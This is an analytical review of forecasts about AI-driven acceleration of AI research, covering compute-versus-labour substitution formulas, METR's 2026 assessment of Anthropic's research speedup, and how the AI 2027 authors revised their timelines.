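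Other forecasters have been moving their dates earlier. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares prominent researchers' published forecasts and finds that everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forecasts had shifted similarly between 2023 and 2025, though Besiroglu was an exception. Epoch AI now thinks explosive growth could happen in a wider range of circumstances than it previously thought.

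### Frictions inside research and software work

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, also expects a slower takeoff, but his reasons have more to do with how labs work. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI will become central to building better AI. He argues that this would lead to runaway progress only if models can keep improving themselves, each improvement makes the next one bigger, and the process loses no efficiency. He expects friction to break all three conditions, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

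One source of friction is that agents do best when they have a single number to improve, such as a model's error on a test. The best human researchers make many ideas work together, and a model with a better score is not always more useful. Lambert thinks that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. METR's contest should suit agents because it has one clear score, yet they made only small gains. But Lambert is judging how hard the remaining work is, and he doesn't measure how much efficiency the loop would lose.

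Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the bottleneck is the human work before and after an automated task. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which people decide what to build, a person or an AI writes the code, and people check the result and take responsibility for it. AI has reduced the work in the middle layer. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which AI agents led to eight times as much code but only 30 percent more releases.

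Amdahl's law offers one way to interpret those numbers. If writing code became eight times faster and nothing else changed, a 30 percent gain would imply that coding had taken up about a quarter of the work. Even instant coding would then raise the gain only to 36 percent. This calculation is rough, because agents may write longer programs for the same purpose and each release may contain more. Still, a quarter is consistent with earlier studies, which found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding.

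Narayanan and Kapoor do not think better AI will remove the outer layers. As machines take over simple decisions, people move on to harder ones, and law and custom can require that a person remain responsible. That makes sense for banks and hospitals, but an AI lab running experiments on its own computers has fewer outsiders to answer to, and its managers could let AIs do the checking as well as the deciding. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says he is "not losing sleep" over AI that improves itself, but allows that the view of AI as a normal technology holds "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

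Outside the labs, AI has barely begun to replace workers. In March 2025, New York State added a box to its mass-layoff notices for employers to tick if AI was a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor report that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year and none ticked it. By late May 2026, one company had ticked it, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Employers may have reasons not to tick the box, and AI seems to affect jobs mainly through slower hiring. Federal Reserve economists estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI.

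Full automation of remote work also looked far off in the spring. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) reported in April that AI failed at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects, but also cited METR evidence that AI can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between tidy and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting advanced AI.

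## Whether limited compute holds back automated AI research

A takeoff inside a single AI company would not have to wait for other firms to adopt AI, but it could be limited by a shortage of chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI workforce grows enormously while its compute hardly changes. Whether the larger workforce could produce the forecast speedups depends on how well extra research labour can substitute for compute.

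### Two formulas for research

Greenblatt uses a simple formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

software progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Software progress is the pace at which algorithms improve, and labour is how fast the staff work, not how many there are. Each is measured as a multiple of its starting level. With compute fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress 12.6 times faster. Reaching the 25-fold multiplier that *AI 2027* gives an SAR takes about 350 times the starting labour. Each further gain in pace requires a larger increase in labour, but the pace has no upper limit.

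Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases below about thirtyfold, and finds labour exponents as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, a hundredfold increase in labour gives 4 to 25 times the progress.

A stricter formula has the form of Amdahl's law:

software progress = 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/compute)

Now a hundredfold increase in labour gives about 2.2 times the progress, and so does an infinite increase.

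The formulas differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. This elasticity is 1 in Greenblatt's formula and 0.5 in the stricter one. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and fixed compute limits how far progress can go no matter how much labour a lab adds. There is no such limit when it is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes.

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research group Forethought, calculated several of these ceilings in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), giving labour and compute equal weight. The last column compares the results with the AI 2027 multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000.

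| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible software progress | Largest AI 2027 multiplier below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | None |
| 0.71 | 6x | 5 |
| 0.83 | 32x | 25 |
| 0.91 | 1,024x | 250 |
| 1 | No ceiling | 2,000 |

Small differences in elasticity therefore determine how much of the scenario is possible. They also affect how much labour it takes to get close to a ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.83, a 25-fold speedup needs about three million times the labour, compared with 625 times at an elasticity of 1. Economists' estimates for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would rule out the later stages of the AI 2027 takeoff if they applied to AI research.

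### An attempt to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more companies increased their compute per researcher in response, the higher the estimated elasticity.

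Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run on models nearly as large as its largest, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

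The two estimates disagree because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies spent a rising share of their research money on compute as each unit of it got cheaper, which looks like a switch to the cheaper input. But an experiment at the size of the largest models got more expensive, even relative to wages. Spending a rising share on something whose price is also rising suggests that companies could not do without it.

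The data are too weak to show which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though this is the input the second estimate is supposed to test. The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated compute prices. A different method lowered it to 0.89, which is just low enough to make compute and labor complements.

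### Davidson's replies and the problem of scale

Davidson thinks estimates from other industries exaggerate how much limited compute would slow AI research. They come from periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, which brings the elasticity of substitution closer to 1. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise a lab in days or weeks. Better algorithms would also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips.

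His main reason is that scarce compute would have to block every possible route to better AI, and there are several. AIs might extrapolate from small tests, for example, or build better software around existing models. He also finds the ceilings too low because, like the AI 2027 authors, he expects abundant expert labour to get far more out of each experiment. He considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible and thinks the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. Conversations with AI researchers informed this judgement, but he also cites the poll of eight that Kokotajlo and Lifland used, so his view is not fully independent of theirs.

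Davidson adds that the exact elasticity within this range matters little early on. But under his formula, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress 32 times at an elasticity of 1 and only about 10 times at 0.83. He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. Erdil's 10 percent estimate was for a somewhat milder event within a decade.

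Davidson also responds to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. He notes that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments are possible now than ten years ago. If research depended on those experiments, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

His colleague James Tillman has pointed out a reason it might not have. Some algorithms help only at large scale, a problem the two discuss in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). As companies trained larger models, old inventions kept becoming more valuable, which could look like a steady supply of new ones.

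Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an example of an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale. To match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations, the design it replaced would need about six times as much compute. At 10¹⁷ operations it would need 28 times as much, and at the scale the transformer's inventors used in 2017 it would probably have needed about 91 times as much.

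A 2025 study cited by Forethought added up such gains and estimated that algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. A lab with a fixed stock of chips might therefore start from roughly half the historical pace, before any help from AI. Its automated researchers might also miss good ideas that look unimpressive in small tests. A survey by University of Chicago researchers, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

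These figures cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The later training that produced reasoning models may also depend on scale, but nobody has measured that dependence as cleanly. On the other hand, today's data centres may have made practical some algorithms that nobody could usefully test before, which would leave more for automated researchers to find.

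Davidson takes a similar view of data. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. He concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even with enough chips, a lab could find each new idea harder to discover than the last. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if labour easily replaces compute, progress can run away on fixed compute only if each doubling of research effort produces more than one doubling of software efficiency. With Greenblatt's exponents, it must produce about 1.8 doublings, because doubling labour alone raises total research effort by only 46 percent. If labour and compute are complements, ideas would have to get easier to find so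 quickly that human researchers could set off runaway progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the real feedback loop in AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that labs may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. He still expects very rapid progress, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, and new evidence on that point appeared within six weeks.

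### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team reviewed benchmark results for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the team found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers.

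METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggested that this figure may be lower because either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

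METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders cannot check the finding most relevant to the economic critique.

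A doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a much larger speedup for researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who is at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Part of overall progress comes from training compute, whose growth was not speeding up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. They have also been using up the easier ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold.

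But these numbers do not rule out the stricter formula. The AI 2027 team calculates that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speedup of overall progress from AI. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, the pace of software progress has roughly doubled. Greenblatt's formula then requires researchers to work about 3.7 times as fast, and the stricter formula requires about 14 times. The staff's estimate is closer to 14. It may be exaggerated, or Cotra may be right that harder problems have offset much of the gain. The stricter formula can be tested because it limits the overall speedup from AI labour alone to about 1.8. A clearly larger speedup would refute it, unless extra compute were responsible.

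### Tadepalli's case for research compute

Extra compute may already have caused part of the acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute labs use to train models from the compute they use for experiments, and either could become a bottleneck. METR's finding concerns only training compute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become twice as productive has good reason to double the compute for testing their ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both inputs doubles progress, with labour contributing 55 percent of the gain and compute 45 percent. Applying this split to the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI gives 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to research compute.

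Comments from Anthropic's staff fit this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, quotes one researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." Tadepalli also thinks METR saw no shortage of compute for experiments because Anthropic could add more. If so, we can infer little from METR's observation about a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips.

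The argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, not on a measurement of its research compute. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. However, fast growth can explain an acceleration only if research compute is growing faster than it was before. Rising costs might also have held Anthropic back, although Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would return to 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

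Both attributions can be reasonable. If Anthropic bought more experiments because AI had made them worthwhile, AI set off the whole acceleration. But with no extra chips, AI with a 44 percent share would have made progress about 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast.

### How the AI 2027 authors changed their forecasts

The AI Futures Project pushed its forecasts later in December 2025, partly because its new model predicted smaller speedups from AI before coding is fully automated. It also graded the AI 2027 scenario. It first estimated that AI had advanced in 2025 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

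The group's dates moved earlier again during 2026. In August, Kokotajlo gave an SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They calculated that the current speedup from AI was five months ahead of the speedup in *AI 2027*, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

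The forecast puts an SAR in July or September 2027 if the recent improvement in research taste continues in a straight line, and in mid-2028 if the speedups that staff report are extrapolated instead. Its authors also ran their existing model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the median moved later because recent growth then looked less steep.

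The February date deserves less weight than the others because the surviving simulations are outliers from a model that had just failed an important test. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speedup by November was under 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this failure. They tried changing the model's parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion about the cause. The first likely explanation they list is coding by AIs that can't quite automate it fully. They also infer that each further gain in measured ability has recently increased research speed by more than the one before. If so, partial automation helps more than the model assumed, which counts against Newman's expectation that uneven abilities would keep early speedups small.

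The report changed the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's views much less. He already expected rapid progress, so it moved him only slightly towards expecting faster outcomes and fewer bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he accepts that progress has roughly doubled and thinks that people who were surprised had underestimated the trend. But he allows that the estimates could be wrong, that labs could still hit a bottleneck, or that the results could matter less than people expect.

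The lower estimates in METR's report would have surprised forecasters far less. If progress has sped up 1.4-fold, as the comparison across all developers suggests, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the speedup, then AI alone has sped it up about 1.3-fold. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a figure between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.
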